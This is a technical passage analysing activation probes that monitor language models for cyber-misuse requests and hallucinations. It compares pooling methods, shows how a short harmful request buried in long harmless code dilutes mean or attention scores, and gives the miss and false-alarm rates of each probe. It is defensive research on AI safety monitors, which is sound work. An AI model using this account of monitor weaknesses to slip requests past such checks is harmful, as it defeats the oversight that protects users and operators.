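Whether input or pooling matters more depends on the task. On the chemical data, switching to MLP outputs improved results by more than the 2 to 3 points that separated the two window methods. On the biological data, the best source beat the residual stream by only 1.5 to 3.6 points, while the new training method added 14 to 20. The number of layers also mattered in the experiments of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, where a probe reading all layers missed about 1.4% of successful attacks and probes reading fewer layers missed more.

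## Long inputs: cyber-misuse detection in Gemini

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 20 tokens that each score 5, while every other token scores −1. The probe flags the prompt if the pooled score is above 0. The table shows how the pooled score changes as the harmless text around the request grows. The attention probe gives each token in the request a logit 3 higher than the other tokens, so it gets about 20 times the weight.

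| Length in tokens | Mean | Attention, logit lead of 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 5 |
| 1,000 | −0.88 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.77 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 5 |

The mean drops below the threshold once the prompt exceeds 120 tokens. With learned weights, the output stays above it until about 2,000 tokens. To keep the output above 0, the harmful tokens need at least a sixth of the total weight. In a prompt of n tokens, their logits must therefore exceed those of the other tokens by at least ln((n − 20)/100), which is 2.3 at 1,000 tokens, 4.6 at 10,000 and 9.2 at a million.

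*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a general version of this for the attention inside language models. If the logits stay within fixed bounds, every softmax weight shrinks as the number of items grows. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that any fixed lead eventually becomes too small as the context grows. The same holds for the softmax in a probe. A probe trained on prompts of 1,000 tokens can classify them correctly with a lead of 3, so training does little to increase the lead to 9.

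### What noise adds

Real token scores vary, which affects the mean and the maximum differently. Suppose the scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The harmful request raises the mean of an n-token prompt by 120/n, while the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 1/√n. This increase is 12 times the noise at 100 tokens, 1.2 times at 10,000 and 0.12 times at a million. At moderate lengths, an operator could make mean pooling work by lowering the threshold for longer prompts. At a million tokens, this fails because the noise hides the request.

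The maximum keeps the harmful score of 5, but the highest noise value among n tokens also grows with n, and its average is at most about σ√(2 ln n). The next table applies this to a completely harmless prompt whose scores average −1.

| Length in tokens | Average highest score, at most about | Chance that at least one token exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 27% |
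| 1,000,000 | 4.3 | almost 100% |

A threshold of 3 that works well on short prompts would therefore flag almost every prompt of a million tokens. In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, which slows the growth, but occasional extreme scores can speed it up.

Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum helps with both problems. The average of ten independent noise values has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the highest window in a harmless prompt of a million tokens averages at most about 0.7. A window inside the harmful request still averages about 5.

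Two experiments on ordinary answers show that length matters well below a million tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tested hallucination detectors on answers from Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Raising the limit on answer length increased the average length from 237 to 922 tokens, and max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points. Since AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, the mean-pooled detector fell further behind at ranking them, not just at a fixed cut-off.

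Attention weights don't always help with longer texts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a class-balanced attention probe came close to mean pooling on short answers but did substantially worse on long ones. Stronger weight decay reduced the gap in some tests but did not close it. The arithmetic above assumes that the query already gives harmful tokens more weight. If training hasn't produced such a query, learned weights can be worse than equal ones.

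### Training on short prompts, testing on a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They list 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens), 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They left long prompts out of the training data because the activations don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probes.

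To make the long harmless test prompts, the team took real coding requests and added code from public repositories before or after each one until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team built the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01% of such a prompt. This tests whether a probe can find a compact request in unrelated code, but it is a poor test of whether the probe can detect harmful intent that builds up gradually over a long conversation.

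Seven other test collections contain shorter prompts, including ordinary coding requests, harmless questions about cybersecurity, attacks over several turns, and known jailbreaks applied to harmful requests. In another collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story.

For each design, the team trained 100 probes with different random seeds. It kept the one with the lowest error on validation data and used the same data to choose the threshold. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so performance on long prompts affected neither choice.

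The overall error combines nine error rates in three groups: false alarms on ordinary traffic (weight 50), missed attacks (weight 5), and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions (weight 2). The published totals match these weights if one first averages the rates within each group. One percentage point of false alarms on the long harmless prompts then adds as much to the overall error as 25 points of missed long attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never flag ordinary prompts.

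### MultiMax and rolling attention

Kramár and colleagues designed two pooling methods for long prompts. Both first send every activation through a small MLP with two layers of width 100. If yⱼ is the result for token j, a MultiMax probe with H heads computes

S = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

Each MultiMax head has its own value vector and contributes the score of its highest-scoring token. It uses no query or weighted average, so additional harmless tokens can't lower the result. *Speculative Probing* (2026) has since used MultiMax as a baseline on four other monitoring tasks, including detecting repetitive reasoning.

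The max of rolling means attention probe, or rolling attention for short, combines attention with the windows of McKenzie and colleagues. With uⱼ as the exponential of token j's logit and sⱼ as its score, a window of ten tokens ending at position t has the value

V_t = (u_(t−9)·s_(t−9) + … + u_t·s_t) / (u_(t−9) + … + u_t)

The output is the highest V_t in the prompt. Only the ten tokens in the window appear in the denominator, so tokens outside it don't reduce a token's weight. In the opening example, a single harmful token with a logit lead of 3 would get 69% of the weight in its window and raise the window's value to 3.1, whether the prompt had 100 tokens or a million. The maximum is still sensitive to noise, but averaging within the window reduces this problem.

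In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the ordinary attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their motivation for MultiMax, which is that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long contexts.

### The same training with different pooling

The main results include pairs of probes whose scoring functions have the same form and are trained the same way. The probes in each pair differ only in how they pool at test time. The EMA recipe is the one from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues described in the previous section.

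| Trained as | Pooling at test time | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, mean-pooled | EMA, then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| MLP with attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MLP with attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MLP with rolling attention | Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
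| MLP with rolling attention | MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| MLP with rolling attention, 20 heads | Rolling attention | 5.19% | 1.0% | 2.74% |
| MLP with rolling attention, 20 heads | MultiMax | 0.0% | 6.53% | 4.50% |

In all four pairs, the rule that depends more on peak scores missed fewer long attacks and flagged more long harmless prompts.

Comparing the two linear probes shows most clearly where the gains come from. The miss rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts if the test had 231 long attacks, in which case mean pooling missed 229 and the EMA missed four. A linear scorer trained only on short prompts therefore gave tokens in most of the buried requests high enough scores to detect them, without any nonlinear scoring, but averaging hid those scores. However, the EMA also flagged 110 of the 812 long harmless prompts, compared with four for the mean. The EMA's overall error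 was higher, and for a service that handles mostly harmless traffic, the extra false positives outweigh the extra detections.

Switching the attention pair to MultiMax removed all the misses, but MultiMax flagged 357 of the 812 harmless prompts. One likely reason is that it ignores the query, so a high-scoring token that had little weight in training, like "jammer" in the earlier example, can determine the result.

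Rolling attention avoids much of this problem. Kramár and colleagues apparently also used the windows during training, so a high-scoring window in a harmless prompt increased the loss even if the rest of the prompt scored low. Switching this probe to MultiMax raised the false alarm rate on long inputs only from 1.23% to 1.85%.

Training with MultiMax from the start was not enough. The resulting probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. This may be partly because MultiMax sums over heads, and each head adds its own highest noise value. The score then drifts more with length as heads are added, unless training scales the heads down or their noise partly cancels. Going from 10 to 20 heads also increased false alarms on long prompts when the rolling probe used MultiMax.

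Peak-based pooling also caused false alarms on some shorter inputs. The published percentages suggest that the test included 61 harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Mean pooling flagged five of them, and the EMA flagged 46. The ordinary attention probe flagged two, while the version with MultiMax flagged 43. A conversation that mentions exploits without asking for an attack has many tokens that could produce a high peak.

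### How far threshold and seed affect the pairs

These comparisons nearly isolate the effect of pooling, but Kramár and colleagues selected the best of 100 seeds separately for each pooling rule and then set a new threshold. Two rows with the same training method may therefore differ in weights as well as thresholds.

Kramár and colleagues also report errors with missed attacks weighted 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds.

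| Probe | Long attacks missed, weight 5 | Long attacks missed, weight 1 | Long harmless flagged, weight 5 | Long harmless flagged, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 100.00% | 0.5% | 0.00% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.73% | 4.76% | 13.55% | 4.19% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 92.21% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| Attention read with MultiMax | 0.0% | 2.16% | 43.97% | 3.82% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 9.96% | 1.23% | 0.37% |

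With the other weighting, the attention-trained MultiMax probe flagged 3.82% of the long harmless prompts and caught almost 98% of the long attacks, so the 43.97% false-alarm rate is not inherent to MultiMax. The EMA's false alarms also fell by more than two-thirds, but it missed about three percentage points more of the long attacks.

Seed selection must be responsible for some of the changes. Under the new weighting, the false positive rate of the 20-head rolling probe with MultiMax fell from 0.4% to 0.21% on ordinary short prompts but rose from 6.53% to 19.33% on long harmless prompts. Raising a probe's threshold can't increase any of its false positive rates, so the two results must come from different trained probes.

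The thresholds come from short prompts, so the pairs also can't show exactly how well each rule ranks long prompts. Lowering a threshold never reduces the share of attacks caught, so a probe that catches 97.84% of long attacks at a 3.82% false positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.9784 × 0.9618, or about 0.94, on these prompts. The ordinary attention probe might rank long prompts well or badly, because its published results show only that almost all of them fell below its threshold, and the paper gives no AUROC for them. Some of the misses could come from a threshold that is wrong for this length.

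### Where the overall gains come from

The table breaks down the overall error by test collection, in percentage points, using the published rates and weights.

| Probe | From missed long attacks | From false alarms on long prompts | From the other seven collections | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.74 | 0.22 | 4.22 | 6.18 |
| Linear, EMA | 0.03 | 5.94 | 2.66 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 1.54 | 0.00 | 1.99 | 3.53 |
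| Attention read with MultiMax | 0.00 | 19.29 | 2.64 | 21.93 |
| Rolling attention | 0.05 | 0.54 | 2.05 | 2.64 |
| Attention trained on long prompts | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.85 | 2.38 |

Rolling attention improved on ordinary attention by 0.89 points. The whole gain came from long prompts, as expected from the arithmetic, and rolling attention did very slightly worse on the other collections combined. Both probes use an MLP followed by attention, so the difference in pooling explains the gain.

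The gain of ordinary attention over the mean-pooled linear probe breaks down very differently. Only about 0.4 of the 2.65 points came from long prompts, where both probes missed most attacks. The largest part, 1.2 points, came from the known jailbreaks, of which the linear probe missed 70.48% and the attention probe 2.40%.

The attention probe can handle long prompts if it trains on them. With long training examples, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, and its overall error was 2.38%, the lowest of any probe. But training cost 22 times as much, because a program had to keep moving activations in and out of the chips' memory. The team also used smaller batches for this probe, so example length was not the only change. Rolling attention trained only on short prompts and came within 0.26 points of the attention probe's overall error.

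Rolling attention with MultiMax had a slightly lower error (2.50%) than rolling attention alone, but its results varied far more between seeds, so Kramár and colleagues chose the version without MultiMax for their further experiments. To test whether rolling attention's advantage was luck, they repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds, picked the best one on validation data and compared the test errors. Rolling attention beat both linear probes in every resample and ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of them. The evidence is weaker for the MultiMax version, which beat ordinary attention in more than 91%.

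The resampling measures only variation between random seeds, not the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts or the effect of the weights chosen for the overall error. When a missed attack has a weight of only 1, ordinary attention has an error of 0.94% and rolling attention 0.88%, so most of the advantage disappears. Kramár and colleagues initially used that weighting but dropped it because it led to extremely high miss rates. Their new weighting is reasonable for a monitor that should catch attacks, but the size of the reported gain depends on it.

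The ordinary attention probe's best seed had a test error of 1.8%, lower than the 2.2% of the best rolling-attention seed. With an error that low, it probably caught most long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts. But identifying this seed required the test results, and validation selected one with an error of 3.5%. For rolling attention, the selected seed had an error of 2.6%, and the median seed 2.7%. The windows may therefore help mainly by making a good probe easier to obtain from short training and validation data, rather than by making a better one possible.

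### Architectures found by automated search

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions, to search for better probes. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. They tested an early design and the final one, both of which take maxima over the tokens much as MultiMax does. The early one adds a learned weight for each head and had an overall error of 2.87%. The final one also uses the lowest score in each head and multiplies scores by learned gates, and its error was 2.53%.

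In the resampling test, the final design was indistinguishable from rolling attention. It beat ordinary attention in more than 96% of resamples, but this comparison is flawed because, according to the appendix, AlphaEvolve received feedback on long prompts during the search, even though both probes trained on short ones. The search could therefore favour designs that happened to work on long prompts, while the team chose the attention probe's seed using only short prompts. The final design also changes both the scoring and the pooling, so its gain over attention doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

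Length was also a problem for some of the language models the team tested as monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41%. Flash had the lowest overall error of any single classifier, 2.04%. The rolling attention probe came fairly close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

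### The comparisons that are missing

The attention probe's 2.65-point gain over the mean-pooled linear probe can't be split into pooling and scoring using the main results, which include neither a mean-pooled MLP probe nor an attention probe with linear scoring. In their introduction, Kramár and colleagues refer to a chart for the advantage of MultiMax over mean-pooled MLP probes, but none of their tables of cyber results lists an error for a mean-pooled MLP probe. Their revised version doesn't add one, and it has no attention probe with linear scoring either. Every probe in these results that learns token weights also has an MLP.

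The two linear probes, mean-pooled and EMA, had almost the same false positive rate on ordinary short prompts, 1.05% and 1.01%. But the mean-pooled probe missed 70.48% of the jailbreaks, while the EMA probe missed only 2.95%, close to the attention probe's 2.40%. Changing the pooling was therefore enough to close nearly all of the gap in missed jailbreaks between the mean-pooled probe and the attention probe on these prompts. Many jailbreaks add text around a harmful request, so dilution may affect them even when the prompt is short.

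The MLP may still have helped the attention probe distinguish talk about attacks from requests for them, although the learned token weights may have been enough. The EMA flagged more harmless cybersecurity questions than the mean, 16.78% compared with 11.41%, and far more of the harmless conversations. The attention probe flagged only 10.07% of the questions and 3.28% of the conversations.

The linear baseline may also be weaker than necessary. On a set of short public datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that their own linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression, and they attributed the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. If the same settings weakened the linear probe in the cyber tests, some of the 2.65 points come from those settings rather than from pooling or nonlinear scoring. The two missing probes would take fairly little work to add, since the team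 stores its activations on disk so that it can try new designs quickly.

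## Nonlinear scoring when the pooling is held fixed

Measuring what a nonlinear scorer adds requires comparing it with a linear one under the same pooling rule. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for harmful prompts in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each prompt at one layer, then trained linear, MLP and polynomial classifiers on the averages. Every classifier received the same vector for each prompt, so pooling can't explain differences in their results.

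The main dataset was WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 training texts and 1,700 test texts, labelled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are deliberately hard to classify. Oldfield and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training texts for validation. They used activations from four models: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.2-3B. They also trained on BeaverTails, but its labels apply to a question and its answer together, so they are only a rough guide to whether the question is harmful. The paper gives the BeaverTails results only as charts.

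### A linear probe with extra terms

A polynomial classifier adds products of coordinates to the linear probe's weighted sum of the averaged activation z. The second-degree term multiplies pairs of coordinates, the third-degree term multiplies triples, and so on. An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 coordinates, so a separate weight for every pair would take about 29 million parameters, and one for every triple about 155 billion.

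Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by learning 64 directions for each degree. Up to degree n, the score is

P_n(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, for k from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64

The classifier projects z onto each direction u, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a learned weight λ. The powers produce products of coordinates. For example, if u = (1, 1), squaring the projection gives (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂², which includes the product z₁z₂.

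The paper calls this a truncated polynomial classifier because an operator can stop after any degree. Stopping after the first gives the linear probe. Training starts with an ordinary logistic regression, then adds one degree at a time up to the fifth, freezing the weights already learned before training each new term. The polynomial is therefore compared with a properly trained linear probe, and the later terms can only correct that probe's output.

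### How much the extra terms add

The paper reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold, here a predicted probability of 0.5. The next table shows the test results for layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 | Gain over linear |
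|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,377 | 86.86 | |
| Bilinear (products of pairs) | 344,129 | 87.82 | +0.96 |
| MLP | 1,382,147 | 88.20 | +1.34 |
| Polynomial of degree five | 1,381,889 | 88.50 | +1.64 |

The polynomial gained 1.64 points with 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe. The MLP, with about as many parameters as the polynomial, came within 0.3 points of it, so the kind of nonlinearity made little difference here.

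The team also compared the linear probe and the polynomial at several layers of smaller Llama models, averaging each result over five random seeds.

| Model | Layer | Linear, validation | Polynomial gain, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial gain, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 94.99 | +2.01 | 84.47 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 95.21 | +1.91 | 84.49 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 95.52 | +1.73 | 84.62 | +0.16 |
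| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 95.08 | +2.10 | 83.18 | +1.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 94.53 | +2.37 | 82.79 | +1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 96.04 | +1.33 | 85.23 | +0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 96.35 | +1.20 | 84.84 | +0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 96.14 | +1.33 | 84.10 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 95.75 | +1.48 | 83.17 | +0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 95.24 | +1.77 | 83.94 | +0.16 |

Over these ten layers, the polynomial gained an average of 1.7 points on the validation data but only 0.5 on the test data. At layer 12 of the 8B model, it closed a third of the gap to a perfect F1 on the validation data but less than 3% on the test data. The validation texts are a random sample of the training collection, so the extra terms seem to fit patterns that are partly specific to that collection. With about 1,700 test texts, a gain of a few tenths of a point also depends on only a handful of prompts, and averaging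 over seeds doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

The choice of layer mattered more than the polynomial's extra terms. Reading layer 10 of the 8B model instead of layer 20 raised the linear probe's test F1 by 2.06 points, more than the polynomial gained at any layer in the table. On the 3B model, the polynomial helped most at layers 16 and 20, where the linear probe did worse. At layer 12, which had the best validation results for both classifiers, the polynomial gained only 0.16 points.

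The gain was larger than average for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination.

The extra terms also matter mostly for borderline prompts. Oldfield and colleagues tried a cascade that computes the next degree only if the current prediction is uncertain. With suitable cut-offs, it often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe, so the linear term was enough for most prompts.

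A polynomial probe with a single direction per degree often failed to beat the linear probe reliably, while probes with 32 to 256 directions all worked similarly well. Raising the degree from five to ten improved results little. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small training sets, where they expect both polynomials and MLPs to need stronger regularization.

### The same classifiers on other datasets

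When Oldfield and colleagues applied the Gemma classifiers to other collections without retraining them, one of the gains from nonlinear scoring was much larger than the small gains on the WildGuardMix test set. The MLP in this comparison is an early-exit version, which can output a score after each of its layers.

| Test collection | Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
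|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.69% | 12.53% | 46.27 |
| ToxicChat | Early-exit MLP | 82.79% | 10.07% | 52.97 |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.24% | 7.99% | 57.66 |
| OpenAI moderation data | Linear | 85.44% | 32.64% | 66.27 |
| OpenAI moderation data | Early-exit MLP | 89.66% | 34.46% | 67.39 |
| OpenAI moderation data | Polynomial | 90.04% | 31.95% | 69.02 |

The threshold alone can't explain the polynomial's gain on ToxicChat. To flag as few harmless prompts as the polynomial, the linear probe would need a higher threshold, and it would then catch at most 78.69% of the harmful ones, compared with the polynomial's 82.24%. The same argument holds for the polynomial on the moderation data, but not for the MLP, which caught more harmful texts than the linear probe and also flagged more harmless ones.

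The size of the F1 gain on ToxicChat needs careful interpretation because only about 7% of the 5,083 prompts are labeled toxic, so false alarms strongly affect precision. ToxicChat and the training data also have different standards for what is allowed. For example, "Show me some bikini wallpapers" is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but both nonlinear classifiers flagged it. On a third dataset, 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, the linear probe missed only two, which left almost no room for improvement, and the polynomial missed none.

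### What a nonlinear function of an average can detect

In these experiments, the gain comes from nonlinear scoring. The classifiers apply their nonlinear step only after averaging, so the gain does not establish that the model encodes harmfulness nonlinearly at any single token.

Suppose the first coordinate of a token's activation is 1 when the token is part of a request for attack code, and the second is 1 when the token refers to a software vulnerability. The table shows four texts of two tokens each.

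| Text | Token activations | Average | Product of the two averages | Average of each token's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features in one token | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The features in different tokens | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attack code only | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerability only | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

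A mean-pooled linear probe can't flag the first two texts and pass the last two. The average (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its linear score is halfway between their scores and can't exceed both. The product of the averages separates the two pairs.

In the second text, no token carries both features, and a linear probe could detect each feature from the token that carries it. The product still detects the combination because averaging puts both features in one vector. A nonlinear classifier can therefore outperform a linear one on averaged activations even if the model encodes every relevant feature linearly.

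The second-degree term shows how much room there is for such combinations. If z is the average of n activations, then

(u·z)² = (1/n²) Σₛ Σₜ (u·xₛ)(u·xₜ)

For a text of 100 tokens, this is a sum of 10,000 products, of which 100 multiply a token's projection by itself and 9,900 combine different tokens. How much each product contributes depends on the text, but a gain from this term can't show whether the useful combinations occur within tokens or between them.

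Oldfield and colleagues can trace a decision to pairs of coordinates, which they call neurons. The classifier scored a request for nuclear bomb instructions at 18.11 after the second-degree term. Of more than 14 million pairs, the two most influential each raised the score by only 0.005. This calculation gives each pair's exact contribution, but both coordinates are averages, so their values may come largely from different words. The researchers also acknowledge that these combinations are dense and hard to interpret.

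Applying the network to each token and then averaging its outputs removes the products between tokens, so in the second text the product would be 0. A gain from that design would be better evidence of nonlinear structure at single positions. Even then, attention inside the language model may already have combined information from several tokens at one position.

Like an MLP on averaged activations, an attention probe can let one token affect how much another counts, but it does so with learned token weights and linear scores. The MLP and the learned weights may therefore detect some of the same combinations, so the gain from using both in one probe may be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

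A nonlinear scorer doesn't undo dilution, however. Suppose one token has a projection of 10 on some direction and all the others have 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the average projection is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. Doubling the length divides the average by 2, its square by 4, and its fifth power by 32, so the higher-order terms lose such a signal faster than the linear term does.

### Applying the network before or after pooling

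In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the hallucination detectors with max pooling did better when the network came before pooling, while those with mean pooling hardly changed. For a network with one hidden layer of 256 features, the two orders are

- network first: S = Σⱼ wⱼ · poolₜ(ReLU(Wⱼ·xₜ))
- pooling first: S = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(Wⱼ·poolₜ(xₜ))

Here pool is the mean or maximum over tokens, taken separately for each coordinate. The table shows how much the AUROC changed across four datasets of short factual questions when the network was applied before pooling.

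| Model | Change with mean pooling, in points | Change with max pooling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 to 0.0 | +2.0 to +3.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −0.1 | +0.7 to +1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.2 to +0.1 | +1.6 to +5.7 |

The largest gain, 5.7 points, was on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

Under mean pooling, the two orders allow different nonlinear combinations, as the attack code example showed. Pooling first allows products between tokens but hides which features occurred in the same token. Running the network first preserves that information but doesn't allow products between tokens. Since the results were almost identical, neither ability seems to have mattered much for these answers, which averaged only 6 to 35 tokens. One possible reason is that the useful signal was mostly linear, in which case a mean-pooled linear probe, which the paper didn't include, would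 have done about as well.

Max pooling behaves differently because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Taking the maximum after ReLU therefore gives the same result as taking it before:

maxₜ ReLU(Wⱼ·xₜ) = ReLU(maxₜ Wⱼ·xₜ)

The network-first version computes 256 linear scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score over the text, replaces negative maxima with zero and sums the results using learned weights. It differs from a 256-head MultiMax probe only in the cut-off at zero, the learned weights and the lack of the MLP that Kramár and colleagues put in front of theirs.

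The better order improves results because it takes the maxima along directions learned for the task, whereas the other order takes them along the model's own coordinates, which need not mean anything individually. The network can't recover the learned maxima from the pooled vector. The improvement therefore doesn't require any nonlinear scoring of individual tokens. With max pooling, scoring and pooling can't be judged separately. The improvement could count as a scoring gain, because the network now processes tokens, or as a pooling gain, because the text is now represented by 256 learned maxima.

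### More features with the same pooling rule

The experiment on order isn't a test of linear against MLP scoring, because both versions contain the same nonlinear network. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* comes closer to such a test when it varies the number of features. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Number of features | Mean pooling | Max pooling | Lead of max pooling, in points |
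|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.782 | 0.866 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.881 | 0.917 | 3.6 |
| 256 | 0.896 | 0.924 | 2.8 |

With one feature and a positive output weight, the max-pooled network ranks texts as a max-pooled linear probe would, except that it can't distinguish texts in which every token scores below zero. Going from 1 to 256 features raised the max-pooled network's AUROC by 9.1 points here and by 2.2 to 25.3 points across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. But each feature has its own maximum over the tokens, so this gain again combines the effects of scoring and pooling.

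In principle, the results for mean pooling are easier to interpret. Two features are enough to reproduce a mean-pooled linear probe exactly, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so the best two-feature network fits the training data at least as well as a linear probe. If training had found that network, the rise from 0.782 with two features to 0.896 with 256 would suggest a large gain from nonlinear scoring.

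That conclusion depends on how well the small networks trained, and they may have trained poorly. If a ReLU feature is zero for every token in the training data, it receives no gradient and can't recover, which is serious in a network with only one or two features. On the 70B model, the max-pooled AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.691 with one feature to 0.899 with four, which could reflect poor training as well as a need for more features. A logistic regression on the averaged activations would avoid this problem and give a proper linear baseline.

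Max pooling's lead fell from 6.3 points with one feature to 2.8 with 256, so the measured benefit of a pooling rule depends on the scorer used to test it.

The paper's comparison with an earlier detector, HaMI, shows how pooling affects results with a nonlinear scorer. HaMI, from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, gives each token a single score from an MLP with 256 hidden features and averages the top 10% of scores, usually one to three tokens for answers this short. The mean-pooled network in effect also averages MLP token scores, but over all tokens. Without its additional measure of how consistent the model's answers are, HaMI had a lower AUROC than the mean-pooled network in 11 of 12 settings. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.865 for HaMI, 0.897 for mean pooling and 0.924 for the network with a separate maximum for each feature.

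Selecting a few tokens by one nonlinear score therefore did worse than selecting a token separately for each feature. The comparison isn't fully matched, because HaMI used a learning rate five times as high and a different weight decay. Still, all three detectors have hidden layers of the same width, so a more flexible scorer can't explain the order of the results.

### A weak linear baseline can look like a nonlinear gain

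A poorly trained linear baseline can inflate a gain more than any of these effects. On short public datasets, using Gemma-2 9B activations, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.8145, compared with 0.951 for ordinary logistic regression. Their attention probe, which includes an MLP, reached 0.983.

The attention probe appears to gain almost 0.17 over the paper's own linear probe, but it gains only 0.032 over logistic regression. These are differences between medians, so they can't be divided exactly into separate contributions, but most of the apparent gain disappears once the linear classifier is trained well. The remaining 0.032 can't be credited to the MLP alone, because the attention probe also learns how to weight tokens.

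On the Commonsense Morality dataset, the attention probe scored 0.94, compared with 0.86 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues tentatively credit the MLP for the improvement. This is plausible if judging an action means combining several features of a situation, but differences in training settings can also affect a comparison with a published score. The larger gap between their own linear probe and logistic regression shows how much those settings can matter. Training the same attention probe with and without the MLP, on the same activations, would show how much of the 0.08 improvement comes from nonlinear scoring.

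## How to separate a pooling gain from a nonlinear-scoring gain

Comparing a mean-pooled linear probe with an attention probe that contains an MLP gives one difference for two changes. To separate them, an experimenter can train four probes on the same layer and the same texts, crossing linear and MLP scoring with mean and attention pooling:

| | Mean pooling | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scoring | (1/n) Σ v·xⱼ | Σ αⱼ (v·xⱼ) |
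| MLP scoring | (1/n) Σ f(xⱼ) | Σ αⱼ f(xⱼ) |

Here f is the MLP, and the weights αⱼ come from applying the softmax to the logits q·xⱼ.

The comparison isolates the effect of nonlinear scoring only if the MLP changes nothing but the token scores. The MLP therefore has to score each token before the averaging, unlike the classifiers of Oldfield and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues apply their attention probe's query to the MLP's output, so adding the MLP also changes how the probe weights tokens. Both rows of the table above instead apply the query to the raw activation. A fifth probe that applies the query to the MLP's output would test whether nonlinear weighting adds any further gain.

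### Defining the gains and their interaction

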